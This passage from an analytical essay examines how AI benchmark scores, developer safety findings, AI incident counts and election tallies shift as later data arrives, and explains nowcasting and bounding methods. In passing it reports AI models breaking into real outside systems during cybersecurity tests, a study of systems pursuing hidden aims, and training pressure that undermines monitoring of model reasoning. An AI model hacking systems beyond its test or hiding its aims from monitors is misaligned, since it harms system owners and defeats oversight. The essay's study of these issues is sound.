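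Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score probably changed because OpenAI chose among results. Users can run Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI's announcement gives the highest score from any level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent two levels lower. The first score matches the press draft and the second matches the later announcement.

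Publishing the best of several results biases a first figure upwards. If six settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the six scores would be about 2.5 points above their average. An outsider who then ran the model once would usually get a lower score. Reuel and Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the revisions did not surprise him, because the model, its settings and the marking are usually still changing in the days before a launch.

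### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. The adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the standard run.

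OpenAI had explained the difference five weeks before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

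ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the day of the launch. Neither corrects the other, since ARC Prize re-marked nothing and found no error in the lower figure. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions. The adapter measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer built for it, which is more useful to a customer who plans to use them. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with labels.

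Even a single harness can give very different scores. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on its reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning effort setting, including none.

Readers make mistakes when they compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's announcement lists Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol ran with the standard harness. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, whose two changed settings do "not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat. The two models are 54.9 points apart on the standard harness, and the other 37.2 points of the 92.1-point gap come from running Astra with OpenAI's harness.

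Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in the same table. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by the chip company Nvidia, so the table does not reliably show which model plays better with the best available tools.

### When independent tests agree

Gaps as large as o3's may be unusual. Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own results. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025.

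| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, a procedure called a z-test, and counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. None of the eight differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

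The test could detect only large differences. The standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to be about 4 to 6 points away from Epoch AI's to count as significant. The test would easily have detected a gap as large as o3's on FrontierMath. But if a developer had inflated its score by 3 points, the test would have missed it about four times in five at a typical standard error.

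The developers' scores were higher for six of the eight models, and 0.7 points higher on average across all eight, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to +2.5. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Without that score, the average difference rises to 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +3.1. These results are consistent with no bias, but also with the small upward bias that would come from publishing the best of several runs.

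Close agreement on GPQA may not extend to other tests. Multiple-choice questions require little of the harness, the software that runs the model during a test, whereas FrontierMath lets models run programs and ARC-AGI-3 requires them to remember hundreds of moves. The comparison also cannot rule out selective reporting elsewhere. Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version, but Forlini reports that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive difference in the table, at 2.8 points, which is well within the range expected from chance.

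### Safety findings

Safety results also depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes results from an internal test of how safely models operate a computer. The older model, Sol, had a failure rate of 22 percent on its own and 4.3 percent when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Astra's rates were 2.4 percent without the reviewer and 1.8 percent with it. The reviewer therefore reduced Astra's advantage over Sol from almost 20 percentage points to 2.5.

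Many other safety findings are written judgements, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work behind them. The best-documented disagreement concerns Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company rated the danger of catastrophic harm from its models. One of the dangers is that AI could speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this. The company would reach it when it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI was a plausible cause.

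The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a fuller private version along with internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

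METR objected that the public report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

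METR relied on records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself, so it was describing Anthropic's own numbers differently. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's separate estimate for October was also about 2, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Nobody could confidently say which side of the threshold the company was on, yet the public wording placed it below.

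Other estimates of the acceleration also rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists estimates of at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. The last increase is partly due to more complete data, since the public record had lacked models that Anthropic kept internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release one of them, "Model 2", which appears to be more capable than its best released model. But research may also have sped up between estimates, so the earlier ones could have been right when Anthropic published them.

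Readers cannot determine for themselves whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

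Outside review had changed Anthropic's safety documents before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. Citations of such documents should specify which version was read.

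Anthropic has also revised a safety rating after finding its own mistake. Its August report raised the February rating for the risk that models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, attributes the change to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the gap covered 133 million exchanges and about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on the models. The new rating applies to the same period as the old one, so it is a true correction. The August report also rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests. That rating covers later models and events, so it does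 not imply that the February one was wrong.

Another of Anthropic's revisions resembles the growing count of errors in FrontierMath. Developers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but that reasoning is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or penalised it. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed almost all such rewards and penalties, then found more sources of them. The August report estimates that they affected from 0.2 percent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz treats these figures as lower bounds.

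### Directions, and how the cases became known

The table leaves out Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and Anthropic's new misalignment rating, since neither involves a later figure for the same thing.

| Case | First figure | Later figure | How the models then looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Less capable |
| Astra, two lasting revisions | 98.6% and 57.7% | 99.9% and 57.9% | Slightly more capable |
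| Anthropic's models, two lasting revisions | 56.6% and 54.5% | 58.1% and 56.4% | Slightly more capable |
| GPQA, eight models | Developers' scores | Six lower, two higher, none significantly | About the same |
| Chemical and biological risk, February 2026 | "Very low" | "Low" | Riskier |
| Exposure of reasoning during training | Almost all removed | Further sources found | Riskier |
| Acceleration of Anthropic's research, July 2026 | Less than 2 times | About 2 times | Riskier |

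The capability scores moved in both directions, while all three safety findings moved towards greater risk. These counts do not show how often results change, because most of the cases became known only because something changed. Suppose developers publish 1,000 figures and 50 later change. If outsiders write about 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the 950 that do not change, 80% of the figures they write about will have changed, compared with 5% of all figures. The GPQA comparison is the exception, since Epoch AI chose its models without regard to whether the scores agreed, but it covers only eight models and one test.

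Selection may also partly explain the direction of the safety revisions. A risk first rated "very low" can't be revised down much, and a reviewer who finds that a company was slightly too cautious has less to report than one who finds it wasn't cautious enough. All three safety cases also come from Anthropic, which publishes long accounts of its own failures and gave METR access to internal data. A developer that disclosed less would have fewer known revisions, however unreliable its first figures were.

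## Evidence from AI incident counts

AI incident counts also depend on what people disclose, and reporting delays usually leave the most recent counts too low. How much those counts later rise depends partly on how each database adds records.

### How incidents enter the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, relies on reports that people send in. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. By around mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read about an incident, though some use keyword alerts or search for coverage in other languages. Human editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident, adds to one already listed or falls outside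 the database's scope. The AIID held 1,460 incidents by around mid-2026.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when the AIID held 1,460 incidents.

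Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, finds that human editing produces better records but adds them more slowly and favours English-language news. The automated AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, while the human-edited AIID had 362 for all of 2025. January was the last month on the AIM's chart and had the highest count, so an automated count does not necessarily fall in the most recent month.

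The AIM's automation can also record one incident as several entries, because it processes news in rolling four-day windows and may treat articles published further apart as separate events. Coverage of a single incident can continue for months or years. Merging the duplicates later would lower the count, but this change would correct earlier errors rather than add missing reports.

Before an incident reaches either database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and report it publicly. A contributor or a program then has to find the report. Each stage can add delay. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that pursue hidden aims in real use, the last stage, getting a report into a database, can itself take days, weeks or even months.

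### One series in three editions

Each spring the AI Index publishes the number of AIID incidents for the previous year. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, counted 123 incidents for 2023, an increase of 32.3 percent over 2022. Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, counted 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4 percent over 2023. That increase implies a 2023 count of 149, so the AIID had apparently gained 26 incidents for 2023 since the first count, an upward revision of 21 percent.

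Statisticians call each dated version of a figure a vintage. The table lists the vintages side by side and marks figures calculated from a published growth rate as implied.

| Year of incidents | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 (implied) | | |
| 2023 | 123 | 149 (implied) | |
| 2024 | | 233 | 233 |
| 2025 | | | 362 |

According to a footnote in the 2025 edition, the totals keep changing, even for past years. The series must therefore assign incidents to years by the date of the event or of the news about it, because a year that had ended could not gain incidents if the series used the date of entry. The event and the news can have different dates. One of the edition's examples, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, carries the date of the *New York Times* coverage.

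The published growth of 56.4 percent is probably too low, because it compares an incomplete count for 2024 with a fuller one for 2023. Comparing the first counts for each year, 233 for 2024 and 123 for 2023, gives growth of 89 percent. This is the better estimate if both first counts included the same share of their year's incidents. For 2023 that share was 123 out of 149, or 83 percent. At the same share, the 2024 total would eventually reach 282.

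The growth rate in the 2024 edition has the same fault. If the 2022 count did not also rise, replacing 123 incidents with 149 for 2023 would increase the growth rate over 2022 from 32 to 60 percent.

The 2026 edition reports 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, the same 2024 figure as in the previous year's edition. Editors may have added almost no 2024 incidents since then, in which case 362 may be nearly final. Or the chapter may have reused the old figure, in which case the 2025 count could grow to about 440 if it follows the path of the 2023 count. The published figures show 55 percent growth, and the comparison is fair if both are first figures.

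Old versions of incident counts can stay in circulation for a long time. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the 2025 edition's series and still carried it in March 2026. Anyone who combines figures from different pages may therefore be comparing counts compiled at different times.

These growth rates don't measure how much more harm AI caused. Reuel attributes the rise partly to wider use of AI and partly to greater awareness, which leads people to report a larger share of incidents.

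### Estimating what has yet to arrive

Nowcasting estimates the missing part of a count before the late reports come in. Insurers use it to estimate claims that customers have not yet made, and health agencies use it to track outbreaks. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods from both fields.

Most methods of correcting for reporting delay start from a table with a row for each period in which events happened and a column for each length of delay. In this invented example, it is the end of December, and every incident reaches the database no more than three calendar quarters after the quarter in which it happened.

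| Incident happened in | Reported in same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| April–June | 44 | 33 | 22 | | 99 |
| July–September | 48 | 36 | | | 84 |
| October–December | 52 | | | | 52 |

Every column with more than one entry rises from top to bottom. The totals still fall by almost half over the year, because the later rows have had less time to fill up. Epidemiologists call this kind of table a reporting triangle because its filled cells form a triangle.

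The next step is to estimate F, the share of incidents that enter the database within a given time. The calculation works backwards from the longest delay:

- **Two quarters later.** The January–March row had 90 of its 100 incidents by then, so F is 0.90.
- **One quarter later.** The first two rows together had 147 incidents by then and 189 a quarter after that. Since 147 is 78 percent of 189, F is 0.78 × 0.90, or 0.70.
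- **Same quarter.** The first three rows together had 132 incidents at the end of their own quarters and 231 one quarter later. Since 132 is 57 percent of 231, F is 0.57 × 0.70, or 0.40.

The estimated number of incidents, N, is then

N = observed / F(elapsed time)

| Incident happened in | Observed | F | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| April–June | 99 | 0.90 | 110 |
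| July–September | 84 | 0.70 | 120 |
| October–December | 52 | 0.40 | 130 |

Incidents therefore rose by 30 percent. Insurers call this procedure the chain-ladder method.

Calculating F from all the incidents on record overstates the speed of reporting, because a recent incident can be on record only if someone reported it quickly. Of the 335 incidents in the table, 184 (55 percent) entered the database in the quarter in which they happened, but the true share is 40 percent. Using 55 percent would give an estimate of 95 incidents for the last quarter instead of 130.

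Even with the right F, the newest estimates are the least certain. If each incident had an independent 40 percent chance of entering the database in its own quarter, the estimate of 130 for the last quarter would typically be off by about 14, while the estimate of 110 for April–June would be off by 3 or 4. An error in F also matters most for recent periods. If the true share for the last quarter were 35 percent instead of 40, the estimate would be 149 instead of 130.

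### How well nowcasts have worked elsewhere

Cyberattacks are a useful comparison because companies often discover them late and may be reluctant to disclose them. A major 2014 attack on the hotel company Marriott became public only in 2018. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) applied a correction of the same form, N = observed / F, to a database of US cyber incidents. The raw counts fell after 2016, while the corrected counts rose.

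Sangari and Dallal tested the method by predicting how many incidents the database would contain a year later. The predictions for recent months were too low when based on the data available at the end of 2017, and mostly too high when based on the data available at the end of 2018. The test supports the claim that the decline was an artefact more than it supports any particular corrected number.

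Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, studied data breaches, in which outsiders gain access to personal records. ("IBNR" is the insurers' abbreviation for "incurred but not reported".) They fitted a model to the reports available at the end of 2022 and compared its estimates with the breaches reported by the end of 2023. They give the results as insurance costs, at $4.35 million per breach, so dividing by that amount gives the number of breaches.

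| Breaches that happened in | Reported by end of 2022 | Nowcast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| September 2022 | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| December 2022 | 155 | about 265 | 272 |
| All of 2022 | 1,309 | 1,722 | 1,681 |

For the full year, the raw count was 22 percent too low and the nowcast was 2 percent too high. The nowcast was this accurate partly because its monthly errors cancelled out. For September, the model predicted 48 missing breaches when there were 26. Still, its typical error was 3.0 breaches, compared with 26.1 for the basic chain-ladder method.

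The exact figures may not be reliable. Xu and colleagues say their dataset has 859 incidents from 2018 to 2023, but their results imply almost twice that number for 2022 alone. They also exclude any breach that took more than a year to become known. This may leave out many breaches, since just identifying one takes 204 days on average, according to IBM figures they cite.

During England's 2022 mpox outbreak, health officials needed weekly estimates. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) estimated daily cases, each with a range that should contain the final number 95 percent of the time. The ranges contained it about 94 percent of the time.

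However, that score leaves out June 2022 for cases counted by the date symptoms began. Officials had learned these dates from detailed questionnaires, which became optional as the outbreak grew. The share of cases with a recorded date fell from over 90 percent to about 50 percent. The model first overestimated the number of cases and then underestimated it, because it treated the loss of dates as a change in the outbreak.

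Overton and colleagues handled other changes better because they worked with the people who processed the data. When laboratories added a day of checks and stopped processing samples on Sundays, the researchers adjusted the older records to match. With these adjustments, the ranges for cases counted by test date contained the final number 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent without them.

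### Why AI incidents are harder to nowcast

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a nowcasting step in its analysis of the AIID. No published study appears to have checked a nowcast of AI incidents against the number the database later contained. There is good reason to expect larger errors than for breaches or mpox.

The chain-ladder method assumes that delays stay the same from one period to the next. In the AIID, delays depend on how much time editors and contributors have. Suppose new editors in the invented example raise the share of incidents entered in the same quarter from 40 to 60 percent. If 130 incidents happen, 78 enter the database in that quarter. An analyst who still assumes 40 percent will estimate 195 incidents and report a false surge. If a backlog instead cuts the share to 20 percent, only 26 enter, and the same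 method gives an estimate of 65.

Delays can change considerably within a few years. Sangari and Dallal split cyber incidents into those that companies discovered almost at once and those they discovered much later. For the first group, the average delay rose from under 60 days in early 2016 to around 140 in early 2018.

Media attention affects both how quickly incidents enter the database and how many are ever added. A widely reported case may lead journalists to look for older ones, which are then added in a burst. Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust for attention using the number of Google searches for "deepfake" (realistic fake video, images or audio), and they also adjusted for the spread of deepfake software. Their adjusted series changes level in March 2022, while the raw count surged only in 2023. The earlier date depends on how well these measures track media attention and deepfake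 use.

Nowcasting also requires a date for each event, and many AI incidents don't have a clear one. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a Dutch scandal in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of benefits fraud. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, or when the harm to the families ended. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the European Commission's forms ask for an incident's start, end and detection dates without formally defining them, so the end could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

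Changing how incidents are defined or grouped can alter the count even when nothing new has happened. The AIID's editors plan to align their "issues" category, which covers harm that has yet to occur or be detected, with the OECD's hazards. They also have to decide whether many similar harms are one incident or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases of harm and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the 2025 estimate must come from three entries that each describe a general pattern. A nowcast of entries would therefore give little idea of how many people were harmed.

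### Incidents that never arrive

A nowcast estimates how many incidents a database will eventually contain, which can be far fewer than the number that happened. Researchers can rarely measure the difference, but they can for self-driving cars, because companies that test them in California must report collisions to the state within ten days.

Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID for January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay raised it to only 0.20, which was not statistically significant, so delay is not the main reason for the mismatch. Most minor collisions probably never make the news and so never enter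 the AIID, which is built on news reports.

The missing incidents are unlikely to be a random sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors, cautions that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies and that its results may differ for companies that get less coverage. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to catch dramatic harm to a single person much more often than slow harm spread over many. Their example is a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. If nobody sues and no journalist investigates, the case may never enter any database.

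Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether a technology was becoming more dangerous, because the amount people use it also changes. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID's count of self-driving incidents was roughly flat while the cars drove more miles. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although chance could explain the decline.

### Totals and shares

Incidents reported late can only raise a total, but by the completion identity they can raise or lower a share, such as the percentage of incidents that involve deepfakes.

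Many claims about AI incidents concern such shares. MIT publishes a breakdown of AIID incidents, all classified by a language model. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused intentionally. The share attributed to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

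Some types of incident may take longer to enter the database than others, which could distort the latest of these figures. Suppose 200 incidents happen in a year and half involve deepfakes. If 95 percent of the deepfake incidents and 70 percent of the others are in the database when an analyst looks, deepfakes make up 95 of 165 incidents, or 58 percent. The share falls to 50 percent as the rest are added.

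Nobody appears to have published a comparison of early and late AIID entries by type or severity. The nearest evidence comes from Abraham and colleagues, who report a mean delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents and a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021.

These figures do not establish that deepfakes enter the record much faster, because a mean and a median are not comparable. If nine incidents took one day each and a tenth incident took 1,691 days, the median would be one day and the mean 170. The periods also differ, since the self-driving incidents go back to 2014, six years before the AIID launched.

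It is just as uncertain whether incidents reported late are more or less severe than those reported early. A death may make the news at once, while a minor fault may go unreported for months. But some serious harm becomes public only when a family sues or a regulator finishes an investigation.

Delay is unlikely to explain all of MIT's trends, because they began in 2021 and editors have had time to add late reports for the earlier years. The 2025 figures are the most susceptible to delay. The AIID publishes downloadable snapshots of its data, so researchers could compare the incidents listed for one year in an old snapshot with those that editors later added for that year.

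### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how an incident count can grow over a few weeks. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's August report *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google followed, according to the Indian Express's September report *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

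Of these three companies, a tally at the end of July would have listed only Anthropic. Six weeks later, late entries would have added the other two, raising the total and lowering Anthropic's share.

The growing tally does not show that break-ins became more common over the summer, because it tracks when they were announced rather than when they happened. It is also unclear what to add up, since Anthropic's figure of four counts incidents while the headline about Google counts companies. Anthropic's figure also excludes a separate case that UK government testers reported.

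Nowcasting could not have predicted the later disclosures because there were too few cases to estimate F, and the delays may not have been independent. Anthropic's announcement may have prompted other developers to search their own test records. If so, the timing of the disclosures partly reflects when each company started looking.

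## How to report partial results without misleading

Anyone who publishes results in stages can make the early part more like the whole or tell readers what is missing. The shift depends, by the completion identity, on the size of the late part and how much it differs from the early part. Publishers can shrink the late part by processing slow units sooner, and reduce the difference by choosing the early units at random. When they can do neither, they can still calculate how far the total could move.

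### Starting the slow work earlier

In 2020, some states barred officials from processing mail ballots before Election Day. Curiel and colleagues compared how quickly these states and others counted votes, adjusting for the number of mail ballots and the deadline for receiving them.

| Hours after polls closed | Reduction in share of vote reported where states barred early processing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 17.7 points |
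| 8 | 15.1 points |
| 12 | 8.7 points |
| 24 | 5.7 points |
| 48 | 3.4 points |

In other versions of the model, the four-hour effect ranges from 12.9 to 16.2 points. The effect at 24 hours is less certain because it falls to 2.9 points in one version, which could be chance. States that bar early processing may also count slowly for other reasons.

A delay of this size matters if the missing votes differ from those already in. If they lean 20 points more Democratic, for example, having another 17.7 percent of the vote outstanding would put the early margin about 3.5 points further from the final one.

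Florida tabulates early and mail ballots as they arrive. One hour after its polls closed in 2020, it had reported 86 percent of its vote, while eight states had reported nothing.

Processing mail ballots early shortens the misleading period but does not make the first results representative. In 2020 the processed mail ballots favoured Biden, and in 35 of the 43 states that reported votes in the first hour, counties had reported a larger share of his final vote than of Trump's.

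An AI developer can likewise start with the cases that take longest to grade. If human graders need three weeks for 20 long conversations and a program can mark the other 80 cases in an afternoon, the graders should start three weeks before the program. But the developer may change the model in the meantime and have to run the long conversations again.

### Checking a random sample first

Election auditors use random samples so that their conclusions don't depend on the order of the ballots. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) describes a method in which auditors tally randomly chosen paper ballots, then work out how the full result might vary given the ballots they haven't sampled. If the reported winner wins in almost all of these possible results, they stop. Otherwise they enlarge the sample. Rivest notes that statistical audits are often several orders of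 magnitude faster than the original count.

These audits check a count that officials have already reported, but a developer could use random sampling to produce an early figure. Suppose a safety test has 100 cases, 20 of them slow to grade, and the model behaves safely in about 90. A random sample of 20 cases would have a standard error of 6 points and include about four slow cases. Increasing the sample to 80 would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, but the developer would have to wait for about 16 slow cases to be graded.

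The developer must wait for every case in the sample, because publishing whichever cases are ready first would bring back the original bias. An election audit can stop once the winner is clear, but the developer should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping when a score looks good biases the result.

Random sampling works only if every unit is available to draw. Nobody can sample an unreported incident or, as in Bolivia, a tally sheet that has not arrived.

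### Saying what is missing

Readers could not tell from the phrase "with all precincts reporting" that the count was unfinished when Young Kim was ahead. A clearer notice would have given the number and type of outstanding ballots and the date of the next update.

Georgia came close to this in 2020. Its election website listed Election Day, early in-person, mail and provisional votes separately for each precinct, so readers could see that the mail votes were coming in more slowly than the others. Curiel and colleagues downloaded 213 updates from the site.

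A breakdown can mislead if nobody keeps it current. In the national data feed that supplied the *New York Times*, some counties' absentee totals stayed the same for days while their overall totals rose. The feed never showed any absentee ballots for Broward County, Florida, although the county clearly had some.

The number of outstanding ballots may also be an estimate, because officials reject some provisional ballots. Before Orange County's checks in 2018, the accurate description would have been "up to 160,000". Editors of an incident database cannot list reports they have not received, but they can mark recent months as incomplete and add a nowcast with a range.

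### Calculating the lowest and highest possible result

If publishers know how many units are outstanding, they can calculate bounds on the final figure without knowing anything else about those units. They first assume that every outstanding unit goes one way, then that every one goes the other way. For a score between 0 and 1, with a share w outstanding and an early average E,

lowest = (1 − w)E

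highest = (1 − w)E + w

Suppose that a developer will release a model only if it behaves safely in at least 90 of 100 cases. Graders have finished 80.

| Safe so far, out of 80 | Lowest final score | Highest final score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 100 | Undecided |
| 76 | 76 | 96 | Undecided |
| 69 | 69 | 89 | Failed |

The model in the middle row still needs 14 of the 20 outstanding cases to pass, even though its early score of 76 out of 80, or 95 percent, looks comfortable. A model with 11 unsafe results has already failed, but no model can be sure of passing after only 80 cases. If the threshold were 75, the model in the middle row would already have passed.

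The distance between the bounds always equals the outstanding share, here 20 points, however large the test. That is often too wide to be useful, but a developer can narrow the range with a stated assumption. If it assumes the model will handle at least 60 percent of the outstanding cases safely, because past models always have, the range becomes 88 to 96.

These bounds also assume that the existing marks are right. If up to three of the 80 could be wrong, the range widens to 73–99. Incident counts have only a lower bound, because the number outstanding is unknown.

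### New York's ranked-choice primaries

Bounds are harder to calculate in a ranked-choice election, where voters list candidates in order of preference. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. A few late ballots can change who is eliminated first, which changes where other ballots go and possibly who wins.

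*Identifying Possible Winners in Ranked Choice Voting Elections with Outstanding Ballots* (Jelvani and Marian, 2022) presents a program to find every candidate who could still win. The program works out the fewest outstanding ballots that would produce each possible order of elimination, and rules out any order that needs more ballots than are outstanding. Thirteen candidates can be eliminated in more than six billion orders, so the program saves time by dropping every order that begins with an impossible step.

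They tested it on New York City's June 2021 primaries, taking in-person ballots as known and treating absentee, affidavit and emergency ballots as outstanding. In 21 of the 52 contests with more than two candidates, only one candidate could still win. Only nine of these 21 winners already had an unbeatable majority. In City Council District 40, Rita Joseph was the only possible winner even though she had just 25 percent of first choices and led by about 1,000 votes with more than 2,200 ballots outstanding.

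The early order of the candidates also did not always show who could still win. In the race for Brooklyn borough president, the third-place candidate still had a chance even though the second-place candidate did not.

About 166,000 ballots were outstanding in the mayoral primary, and three candidates could still win. The program also calculated the minimum number of those ballots each would need.

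| Candidate | First choices on election night | Minimum outstanding ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Adams | 31.7% | 0 |
| Kathryn Garcia | 19.6% | 15,776 (9.5%) |
| Maya Wiley | 22.2% | 66,440 (40%) |

The minimums apply to each candidate's most favourable order of elimination, so reaching one doesn't guarantee a win, and they aren't probabilities. A week after the election, the city published a ranked-choice count of the in-person ballots alone. In that count Garcia narrowly eliminated Wiley and then lost to Adams, which was only one of the possible outcomes.

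The election-night results are hypothetical, because Jelvani and Marian used ballot records that the city had not yet published. For more than a week, the public had only first-choice totals. When a contest took the program more than two hours, they removed candidates with less than 5 percent of first choices, so the results for those contests are not strictly certain.

Bounds are least informative when many ballots are outstanding. In City Council District 29, a third of the ballots were outstanding, and any of the nine candidates could still have won.

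### Keeping every version

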